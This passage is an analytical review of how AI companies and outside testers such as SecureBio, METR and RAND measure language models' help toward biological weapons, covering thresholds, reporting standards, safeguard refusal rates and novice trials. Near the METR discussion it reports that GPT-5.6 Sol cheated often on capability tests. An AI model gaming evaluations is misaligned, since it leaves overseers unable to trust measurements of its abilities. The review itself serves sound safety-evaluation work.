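Ho and Berg acknowledged that the threshold might make sense if scores can exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not said whether they can. The card also mentioned a "raw uplift" of 0.8. Ho and Berg's best guess was that this meant the difference between the two groups' scores divided by the assisted group's score. For fivefold uplift, this formula gives (125 − 25) ÷ 125 = 0.8. But if scores cannot exceed 100%, the threshold is still out of reach, because perfect plans would give only (100 − 25) ÷ 100 = 0.75.

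The problem lies in the use of a ratio as well as in the number chosen, because the highest possible ratio depends on how well people do without the model. If the control group had averaged 20%, only a perfect score would have reached the fivefold threshold. If it had averaged above about 36%, even perfect plans would have stayed below 2.8 times, the level Anthropic called acceptable. Anthropic reported a margin of 12% to 38% for its control group, so somewhat more able volunteers could have made an alarming result impossible, whatever the model contributed. A threshold for the assisted group's score, or for the gain in percentage points, would not have this flaw.

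The flaw matters less for Anthropic's decision, which depended on the lower threshold of 2.8 times. It would matter a lot if a developer cited a result below five times as reassurance.

### Weak evidence and a justified decision

Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. They still found Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because Anthropic had to rule the danger out, and weak tests are a poor basis for doing so.

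Ho and Berg also considered the objections of the most sceptical experts. One is that making a weapon takes physical skill that people acquire only by practice. Another is that it takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg agreed that the evaluations barely addressed either obstacle, but replied that virologists do not seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles and that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. These replies are the weakest part of their analysis because they rest on how experts talk about the risk, not on measurements of it. A reader persuaded by the objections could accept the rest of the analysis and still think the danger from amateurs is small.

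### Why ChatGPT agent and not o3?

OpenAI had drawn the opposite conclusion about o3 in April 2025. It reported that its Safety Advisory Group had determined that o3 and the smaller o4-mini did not reach the High threshold in biology or any other field. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows what AI companies do about safety, complained in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers usually fail to explain, for biological threats in particular, why results that often look strong should indicate safety.

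*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* disputes OpenAI's finding on o3. OpenAI had published four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It described one as close to saturation, and on the other three o3 matched or substantially beat the experts. The critic thought these results, if anything, suggested dangerous capabilities and certainly did not rule them out. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, but it did not say which results showed that o3 had not yet reached that point or what would have changed its mind.

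Three months later OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High, although its scores were similar to those of o3. The same critic found the new classification believable and raised questions about o3's earlier one. o3 had outperformed 94% of the experts on virology questions in their own specialties, and OpenAI had never explained why this did not amount to meaningful uplift.

OpenAI defended the agent's classification as a precaution. Its researcher Boaz Barak wrote that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In June, the company's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had predicted in an interview with Axios that "some of the successors" of o3 would reach the High level, Futurism reported.

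All of this explains why OpenAI was careful with ChatGPT agent, but not why o3 needed less care. The best reason in the agent's system card is SecureBio's finding that the agent was better than o3 at locating and combining sources, along with OpenAI's point that small improvements add up. But the two models were so close on the main question sets that a reader who accepts "cannot rule it out" for the agent has little reason to reject it for o3. NTI's *Risky Business*, by contrast, praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence. The two assessments can both be right, because OpenAI's caution about the agent in July does not explain its decision about o3 in April.

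### The STREAM reporting standard

One problem was that developers had no common standard for what a report on such tests should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed one in August 2025. Its eight authors included staff of METR, SecureBio, Stanford and GovAI, an AI policy research centre that Righetti had joined by then. They built partly on a checklist he had written for his own critiques and consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

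The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance (3) | The attacker and ability the test concerns; which scores would rule the ability in or out; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading (9) | Number and format of questions; who wrote the answer key; who or what graded the answers, and how reliably |
| Elicitation (3) | The model version, the safeguards active during the test, and the prompts, tools and computing budget |
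| Performance (3) | Average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison (5) | The people who took the same test, their scores, time and resources; or why there was no such group and what to compare with instead |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion and the evidence for it; what would have overturned it; a forecast; the time staff had to study the results before release; any notable disagreements |

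A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets and half a point for each it partly meets. The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for an expert score that readers have to look up in someone else's paper, as Righetti did for ProtocolQA.

McCaslin and colleagues offer a compromise on infohazards. A developer may black out parts of a sample question. It may also withhold a sensitive detail entirely without losing points if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report. Readers could then distinguish withheld details that someone outside the company has checked from plain omissions. The statement's value would depend on how specific the outside party is willing, and allowed, to be.

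The most demanding criterion is that a developer should state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether it had registered this in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. Claude Opus 4's mixed results show why this is useful. Anthropic gave a threshold for most of its tests but never explained how many results above those thresholds, or in what combination, would have counted as crossing ASL-3.

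STREAM grades only the reporting, so a company could earn full marks for carefully describing a useless test. STREAM itself warns against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The first version also leaves out trials with human participants and red-teaming, so it does not cover the weapons-acquisition trial or the experts' sessions with Claude Opus 4.

### How three reports scored

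In October 2025, three of the same authors applied the standard in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). They graded the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed that developers had published that spring. Usually two of them graded each test separately, and then all three settled disagreements. They sent the results to the companies for comment.

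Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were met only partially. No report met the remaining seven. None gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, and none set out concrete conditions under which its conclusions would have been wrong. On the test that each report described best, OpenAI's report at least partially met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's 5 of 19.

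Google DeepMind's low figure limited what readers could learn from its report, which compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models and so showed only steady progress. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and to be plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model, because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Even so, readers of the original report could not have known from it that Gemini was anywhere near expert level.

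In Anthropic's case, they singled out the 33 questions on biological weapons, on which Claude Opus 4 had scored 17. Anthropic published no example questions, so a reader cannot tell whether the test requires recalling facts or planning, or how precise an answer has to be. One redacted question would have helped, and OpenAI had published redacted examples in early 2024.

All three reports predate the standard, and Reed and colleagues cautioned that the reports might not represent later practice. OpenAI's 2026 cards come closer to the standard on one point, because the indicative thresholds and the majority rule for GPT-5.6 let an outsider see which scores would have counted against the company's conclusion.

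### Claude Mythos 5.1 and the higher threshold

By September 2026, the dispute was over Anthropic's reassurance about CB-2, its upper threshold, which covers novel weapons. Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic that the model was unlikely to have crossed this threshold, but they were much less satisfied with how the company had reached that conclusion.

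Most of Anthropic's case was expert opinion. Biologists and chemists had worked with the model and found weaknesses in its strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance. The reviewers estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three had assessed its help with chemical weapons. In groups that small, one unusually generous or severe expert can change the overall impression. Expert reviews also take time, which is scarce just before a release, and Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

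Second, they objected to a test in which the model analyses and designs RNA sequences. Anthropic told human participants to spend no more than two to three hours on it. The model could use its tools for two hours and had a graphics processor and one million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers priced those tokens at $50, using the rate for a related Claude model, and a qualified scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour. They concluded that the humans had received two to ten times the model's resources.

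On those prices alone, the human effort is worth $300 to $750, or six to fifteen times the cost of the tokens, so the reviewers' range is, if anything, cautious. But money is an awkward way to compare the two, because a model can read and write far more in two hours than a person can, and the price doesn't show whether another million tokens would have raised its score. The reviewers suggested a better check, publishing how the score changes as the token budget grows. The objection would be answered if the score had levelled off, but a score that was still rising would mean that Anthropic had underestimated the model.

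The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of the chemical and biological findings, although it had given third parties a nearly final version to examine for other risks, such as the model acting on its own. SecureBio had recently reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports with access to unpublished material, and the reviewers wanted the same for every major release. Their request seems reasonable because so much depends on expert sessions whose records outsiders cannot read.

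### Errors that reading can and cannot catch

A careful reader can find a conclusion that does not follow from the results, a threshold that nobody could reach, two similar models in different categories, or a gap in coverage. For example, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a later comparison of eight developers, recorded that Anthropic's tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 included none for chemical risk, although the ASL-3 threshold covered both chemical and biological weapons.

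Companies that publish the most face the most criticism of this kind. Righetti thanked OpenAI for releasing enough detail to criticise. Epoch found nothing about four developers' testing, so outsiders had no reasoning from them to examine. The shorter list of complaints against those four doesn't mean their record is better.

Some people also contributed to more than one of these reviews. Righetti wrote the critique of o1-preview, commented on Epoch's analysis, and helped write and apply STREAM. Four of the people who created the Virology Capabilities Test gave Epoch feedback on the article that ranked their test above its rivals. This overlap doesn't make the criticisms wrong, and most of them are easy to check, but agreement among the reviews is weaker evidence than it would be if the reviewers had no connection to each other.

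Outsiders cannot tell from reading a report whether its results are accurate. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated its emissions tests, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about the painkiller Vioxx for five years. The reviews described here do not accuse an AI developer of anything similar, but they do show that even honestly reported results can mislead. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59% on the virology test, which makes the newer model look no better than the older one. OpenAI had used a version in which each question has a single correct choice. Reed and colleagues report that SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they must pick out every correct statement, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. A reader of OpenAI's report might have wondered about the format, but could not have found the difference without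 access to the models.

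## Judgements by outsiders who tested the models

Outsiders who run their own tests can find problems that a reader cannot, such as a score that depends on the format of the questions. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose virology questions the developers also use, has produced much of the published outside testing in biology. It found that two recent OpenAI models scored higher than human experts on its tests, but it did not say in its published accounts that either model had reached one of OpenAI's thresholds.

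### How a pre-release assessment works

Before a release, the developer gives the tester temporary access to one or more checkpoints (saved versions of the model). The tester needs a version without trained refusals or content filters to find out what the model can do, and a version with both to find out what a customer could get from it.

SecureBio asks for both kinds of model version. It promises to disclose which ones it had access to and for how long, and to tell readers if its access was too limited to judge something important. It sometimes asks the company to cover the cost of an assessment and sometimes takes no money, but it always discloses the arrangement and refuses any payment that depends on the results.

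The developer sees SecureBio's report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it has no authority to remove unfavourable results. SecureBio withholds information that could be dangerous to release and says whether the omissions affect its conclusions. It publishes its own report alongside the developer's, but only "where public disclosure is appropriate", which leaves it some discretion not to publish.

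SecureBio also tries to prevent models from learning its questions in advance. It keeps some questions entirely private and checks whether models do worse on those than on the rest. Its contracts forbid companies to train on the tests, and it gives them only summary scores so that they cannot target individual questions.

These rules build on AEF-1, a standard that SecureBio helped write as a member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organisations. SecureBio says the standard covers access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and protection of sensitive information. *Five Things*, in the newsletter mattsbiodefense (2026), lists METR, Epoch AI, GovAI and a dozen universities among the other institutions behind it.

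METR worked under tighter restrictions when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of June 2026. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post. METR understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it reports that it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR tested the model's software and AI research skills, not biology, but the same agreement would limit a biology tester in the same way. METR also backs AEF-1, so readers cannot infer the terms of an assessment from the tester's affiliations and need to check them each time.

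The developer also decides whether an outside assessment happens. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which describes its member companies' practice, recommends such assessments "where appropriate" to confirm safety claims or add expertise. AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, has proposed a scale of assurance levels. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute calls for independent safety audits* (2026), today's outside evaluations resemble the lowest level, at which testers have only limited access.

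### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test has 322 questions, many with images, about practical problems in virology laboratories. They cover methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, but SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material.

Experts averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, the figure Anthropic used as its threshold for Claude Opus 4. The average is low partly because a respondent has to pick out every correct statement and no incorrect ones. If a question had five statements, a random guess among the 32 possible combinations would succeed about 3% of the time. The average therefore doesn't mean that virologists fail at four out of five problems in their own laboratories, where they can examine the sample, ask a colleague and try again.

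A model that outscores every expert can diagnose written laboratory problems more reliably than any specialist who took the test. That removes the reassurance of believing that models have only textbook knowledge and lack practical knowledge. The score does not show that a beginner could use the model to get an experiment to work. A beginner would have to notice which details matter and describe them accurately without help, whereas a test question already includes those details. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which discusses another model's results, likewise describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

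Scores from different reports are also hard to compare. *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions in the full test, not 322, and its results cover only the 107 that need no images. Reed and colleagues had already found that developers reported results on different versions of the test.

### GPT-5.5

From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. OpenAI switched off the content filters but left the model's trained refusals in place.

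The later checkpoint scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had recorded for any model. It outperformed every expert, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. GPT-5.5 also did better than the experts on three other question sets, covering molecular biology, dangerous human pathogens and very rare specialist knowledge. These comparisons are incomplete because many experts answered only some of the questions. On the specialist set, SecureBio's chart shows one expert ahead of the model, but that person had answered only two questions in their field.

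GPT-5.5 refused almost nothing on three of the four question sets and about 5% of the fourth, so refusals hardly affected those scores. Refusals were a much bigger problem on tasks that required using software over several steps. The model fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at one DNA design task, and its refusal rates were high on most of the protein design tasks. SecureBio could count a refusal as zero, which understates the model's ability, or leave it out, which in some cases left too few attempts to support a conclusion. The remaining attempts may also be unrepresentative, since models tend to refuse the requests that look most dangerous.

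GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a request from SecureBio and offered a safer alternative, but then included much of what SecureBio had asked for. On one task, it declined in every attempt and still earned marks. The number of refusals can therefore overstate how much protection they give.

Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates and 36 years of laboratory experience between them also spent about 22 hours talking with the checkpoints. One of them gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, and the experiments it proposed largely matched an unpublished study. The model also misread a paper and defended the mistake until the expert pointed it out. A beginner would probably have missed it. Two of the scientists could not determine the extent of the model's knowledge in their virology specialities because it refused so often.

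SecureBio concluded that the refusals probably limited the help available to novices, but that experienced people might still get help with planning and choosing a direction for their work. It had not systematically tried to bypass the safeguards, so it did not know how well they would hold against a determined user.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

For the next model, OpenAI also supplied a helpful-only version, which has no trained refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a task about the screening that DNA suppliers do. The version intended for release refused outright, while the helpful-only version achieved the highest score SecureBio had recorded. The approach it found was already known and would be inconvenient in practice. A tester with only the release version would have learned that the safeguard worked, but not how well the model could do the task.

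| SecureBio test | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 52.0% | About 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 56.2% | About 60% |
| World-Class Bio (rare specialist knowledge) | 53.2% | 68% |

The figures for Sol are for the model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent. SecureBio says Sol scored about nine percentage points higher than GPT-5.5 on World-Class Bio, but the April checkpoint of GPT-5.5 scored almost 15 points lower than Sol. A nine-point gap implies a GPT-5.5 score of about 59%, so SecureBio probably compared Sol with a later version or a different set-up.

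SecureBio's scientists judged that Sol provided "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, but still needed human input because its judgement and perspective were limited. They based this opinion on working with the model, so it is weaker evidence of uplift than a controlled trial would be.

After Sol's limited release, SecureBio tested its safeguards with BioTIER, a set of requests that a model should either refuse or answer. Sol refused 66% of the high-risk requests and answered 99% of the safe ones. The best models refuse more than 90% of the high-risk requests, though this sometimes hinders legitimate users. According to mattsbiodefense, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95% of the high-risk requests but answered only 82% of the safe ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all the safe requests but refused only 49% of the high-risk ones.

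OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for GPT-5.6 "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The BioTIER result is a reason to doubt that claim, because about a third of the requests that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse got through. The result does not directly measure harm, since an answer can be vague or wrong.

### What the testers concluded about OpenAI's thresholds

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 does not mention OpenAI's thresholds. It calls the model's potential to help experts plan "a critical biosecurity consideration", using "critical" in the ordinary sense rather than as the name of OpenAI's upper threshold. SecureBio's published summary on GPT-5.6 Sol gives no verdict either.

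SecureBio's findings are hard to map onto OpenAI's categories. SecureBio saw the clearest benefit for experts, while the High threshold concerns novices, and uplift on dual-use tasks is far short of the help with new threats that Critical requires. The findings are consistent with OpenAI's decision to treat both models as High but not Critical, though they don't establish that the decision was correct.

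METR gave a verdict on a threshold in its own field, AI self-improvement. It did not believe that Sol had reached the Critical level, even though it considered its own measurements unreliable. Sol had cheated so often that METR's estimate of the length of task Sol could complete ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR relied partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so even an outside verdict can depend on the developer's evidence.

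### RAND's argument about false security

RAND, an American policy research institute, has published both reassuring and alarming work on this subject. In a January 2024 study, it asked 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack. All could use the internet, and some also had a chatbot. Walsh (2024) quotes RAND's conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of such an attack by a non-state actor.

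Almost two years later, on 31 December 2025, RAND published the opposite view in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments "may create a false sense of security". They mainly dispute the assumption that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge. They break this knowledge into separate abilities and argue that a model can put much of it into words.

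Brent and McKelvey's main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives without formal scientific training, relying heavily on online sources. They also talked with three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that each gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus from synthetic DNA. In the paper's earlier version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), they add that existing benchmarks overlook the help models give to both skilled people and beginners.

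The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn difficult practical work from text. But he did it in 2011, years before large language model chatbots existed, so it is not evidence of how much they add. His work was also in chemistry. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a sympathetic essay about the paper, reports the claim that this work was more complex than handling animal viruses in the laboratory, but that comparison is the authors' own judgement. The essay also notes that he had to make choices and solve unexpected problems that written instructions did not cover, which a defender of the tacit-knowledge argument could cite.

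The conversations are also weaker evidence of uplift than RAND's earlier study, although they used newer models, because they include no comparison with people who had only the internet. They do undermine any claim that models cannot explain the work at all. The criticism applies most directly to statements like the one OpenAI made about o1-preview, which OpenAI based on the need for hands-on skill, and less to the later announcements, in which developers said they could not rule out the danger.

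Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Brent and McKelvey's paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already made the opposing case, finding that public chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet. It pointed out that information is only one part of the path to an attack, and that researchers had no good model of how better information changes the chance of success. Brent and McKelvey answer the first of these two points more fully.

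RAND has also tested models on narrower tasks. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models on knowledge questions and on writing protocols for common laboratory techniques, partly to find a cheaper alternative to grading by experts. In 2026 RAND tested seven AI agents on choosing and using specialised biological software. As mattsbiodefense reports, the leading models picked a suitable tool about 80% of the time but repeatedly failed to connect the steps into a complete piece of work. The most successful agent used an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Anthropic's models refused most of the tasks, so the ranking partly reflects differences in how often models refused.

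### Government institutes

Government institutes have tested the developers' models too, but secrecy limits what they can contribute to public debate. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has highlighted a Canadian institute's proposal that testers explain their purpose and methods clearly but withhold sensitive details, such as collections of questions about chemical and biological hazards. Outsiders could then assess the design of a government test but could not repeat it.

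Government testing is partly connected to SecureBio's. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) reports that in 2025 SecureBio won a research contract from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and joined another contract to deliver biological evaluations for the EU AI Office.

### The conversations shared with The New York Times

The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) is a reprint of a New York Times article from April of that year. Scientists had shared more than a dozen chatbot conversations with the Times, including some with publicly available models.

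A developer hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a model before release. He said the chatbot had planned an attack in detail and answered questions "that I hadn't thought to ask it". The company then added some safeguards, which he considered insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the company, so outsiders cannot compare his account with the company's public statements about the model.

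Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, shared worrying conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A Google research tool gave another scientist, who remained anonymous, 8,000 words of instructions about a dangerous virus. He said the instructions contained errors but could still have helped someone significantly.

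Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Google said its biologists had found some of the information publicly available and harmless, and its newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. OpenAI said one of the examples would not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm".

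These replies are consistent with the companies' cautious classifications, which concern what a model could do if its safeguards failed. But saying an answer was harmless is a firmer claim than "cannot be ruled out" and needs better evidence. The article gives the companies' conclusions without the analysis behind them. It also withholds the most sensitive details, so readers cannot check the scientists' judgements either.

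The newspaper, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, asked seven experts in virology and biosecurity to review the transcripts. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists refine a plan. Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai in New York, also spoke to the newspaper. He doubted that an amateur could build a virus from instructions but worried about experienced people.

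The transcripts are good evidence that safeguards on released models sometimes failed, but not of how often, because worried scientists chose which conversations to share. They also cannot show uplift for novices, since the people asking were mostly experts who could recognise a useful answer and knew how to follow it up.

### From a score to a risk level

SecureBio's results make the developers' scores more credible. SecureBio scored GPT-5.6 Sol at about 54% on the virology test, close to the 55.5% that OpenAI reported as the best virology result in the model family, although the two may not have used the same format. Because an outsider got nearly the same number, OpenAI's figure is much less likely to be a simple error or invented.

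To confirm a risk level, someone also has to show that a high-scoring model gives useful advice in a real laboratory, that a person with the training described in the threshold could follow that advice, and that following it would make a weapon meaningfully more likely than the internet alone would. Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI work, call the relation between benchmark scores and real-world risk "an open question". Epoch's reviewers had similar doubts. Laboratory trials can test part of this relation.

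OpenAI's wording can obscure these steps. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the system card for a model with extra training on biology, that its biological and chemical evaluations "met our threshold for High capability". This is a stronger claim than "treating" a model as High, but it is a claim about test results. An outsider could reproduce all the results and still disagree that they show what a novice could do.

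Agreement between testers is also less reassuring when they use the same tests. SecureBio licenses its evaluations to several developers, and all the leading developers have cited its work. If its virology questions are a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory, the developers' assessments and SecureBio's own will share that error.

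## Trials with human participants

The most direct way to test whether a model helps beginners is to give it to some beginners and not to others. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people to the two groups by chance, so that neither group is likely to start out much more capable than the other. Both groups can use the internet but only one can use the model, so a difference in their results measures uplift, meaning the help the model gives beyond what a search engine would. The researchers also fix the task and the definition of success in advance, so that they can't look through many outcomes afterwards and pick the one that suits them.

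Researchers cannot ethically ask participants to make a real biological weapon, so they need a substitute task. The early trials used written plans and answers, as did Anthropic's later, small trial with Claude Opus 4. A much larger trial in 2025 used harmless laboratory work.

### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. Each person spent up to five hours on five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The graders did not know who had used the model.

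The experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more on a ten-point accuracy scale than the experts without it. The gain for students was 0.25. Gains in completeness were similar, at 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students, and the model saved no time. None of these differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's tests. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift".

The experts used a version of the model that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. The experts' larger gain therefore does not show that expertise makes a model more useful.

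Gary Marcus, a psychologist and emeritus professor at New York University, objected to OpenAI's use of a Bonferroni correction. OpenAI had tested many differences separately, and the correction requires stronger evidence from each test as the number of tests grows. This reduces the risk that researchers who make dozens of comparisons will report one that looks impressive by chance. Marcus argued that the correction was inappropriate here because the study had one obvious question, whether people with the model were more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that a single test of total accuracy, without the correction, would have given a significant result.

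Marcus was right about that, but two of his other arguments are weaker. On all five tasks, a larger share of the experts with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, and he compared this to five coins all landing tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so the results were not independent like coin tosses, and a slightly abler group could have come out ahead on every task. He also pointed out that on one task four of 25 experts with the model scored at least 8, against one of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable to it about one time in six.

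OpenAI appears not to have answered Marcus publicly, but it had already conceded part of his case in its paper. It warned that standard statistical methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test missing a real danger may do far more harm. It also admitted that it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous, so no statistical test could have shown whether 0.88 points mattered. Some readers left out these reservations. A forum post summarising the study was titled *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability* of attacks, although the text included the caveat that the trial was too small to detect small effects.

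### RAND's trial of attack plans

RAND had announced the results of its own trial six days earlier, in a newsletter headed *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024). The full report, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), centres on 12 of the study's 15 three-person teams. Four of the 12 had only the internet, and the other eight also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Over seven weeks, each team wrote a plan for one of four fictional attacks. Eight experts in biology and security scored how workable the plans were on a nine-point scale.

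Plans by teams with a model averaged 3.30, compared with 3.52 for teams without one. If the models had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear 64% of the time. The four internet-only teams differed among themselves by 1.33 points, six times the gap between the two groups, partly because some scenarios were harder than others. With so few teams and so much variation, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

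The other three teams are more relevant to the developers' thresholds for novices. Two knew little about biology or language models. Both had access to a model, but their plans still scored lowest and third-lowest of all 15. RAND had no equally inexperienced team without a model, so its results do not show whether the model helped. The third team had experience with language models but not with biology, and it scored highest. Mouton and colleagues credited this mainly to the team's careful reading of academic papers.

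One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so its results partly reflect its safeguards. Mouton and colleagues wrote that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. Their statement is more careful than the unqualified conclusion that Walsh quoted from RAND.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Both of these trials assessed only written work, but developers' thresholds concern people who make something. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest trial so far of beginners doing the laboratory work themselves. They describe earlier hands-on studies as rare and either short or limited to about ten people.

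The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet only. All participants first received four hours of training in using language models.

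The participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried a product from one to the next. They gave participants only a goal for each task, leaving them to find a method, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn the equipment without a teacher. Participants could try as often as they liked.

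Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome, completion of the three central tasks, before the trial began. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Task | Succeeded with models (of 77) | Succeeded with internet only (of 76) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 63 | 59 | 0.33 |
| Growing cells (central) | 53 | 42 | 0.06 |
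| Assembling DNA (central) | 12 | 14 | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus (central) | 14 | 9 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 0.29 |
| **All three central tasks** | **4** | **5** | **0.76** |

(Most of the counts for single tasks come from converting the published ratios back into people.)

The developers had some involvement in this trial. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, helped pay for it and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, and Hong and colleagues thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with design and operations. The funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration and blind judging left little opportunity to influence the result.

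### Four successes against five

The headline success rates, 5.2% with models and 6.6% without, reflect a total of nine participants who succeeded. One more success in the model group would have made the rates almost equal, and two more would have put the model group ahead.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the model group. A 6.9-point advantage would mean about ten of the 77 people with models succeeding, compared with five at the internet group's rate. In relative terms, the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed about 13 to be significantly better by the trial's own statistical test.

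The trial was this inconclusive because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, or about 14 people against 31. The specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%, or about nine against 21. The results rule out gains of that many percentage points, but not gains in the same proportion. Both predictions amount to slightly more than a doubling, and the interval extends to at least 2.6 times.

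Hong and colleagues calculate that if models had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. To have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling from the internet group's actual rate, a new trial would need roughly 350 to 400 people in each group, well over four times as many as theirs had.

### The estimate of 1.4 times

Because the main comparison was so weak, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which assumes that the tasks have enough in common for evidence about one to inform the estimate for another. They estimated that the success rate on a "typical" task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with AI models as without them, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. On the same assumptions, the probability that AI models helped at all was 85.5%.

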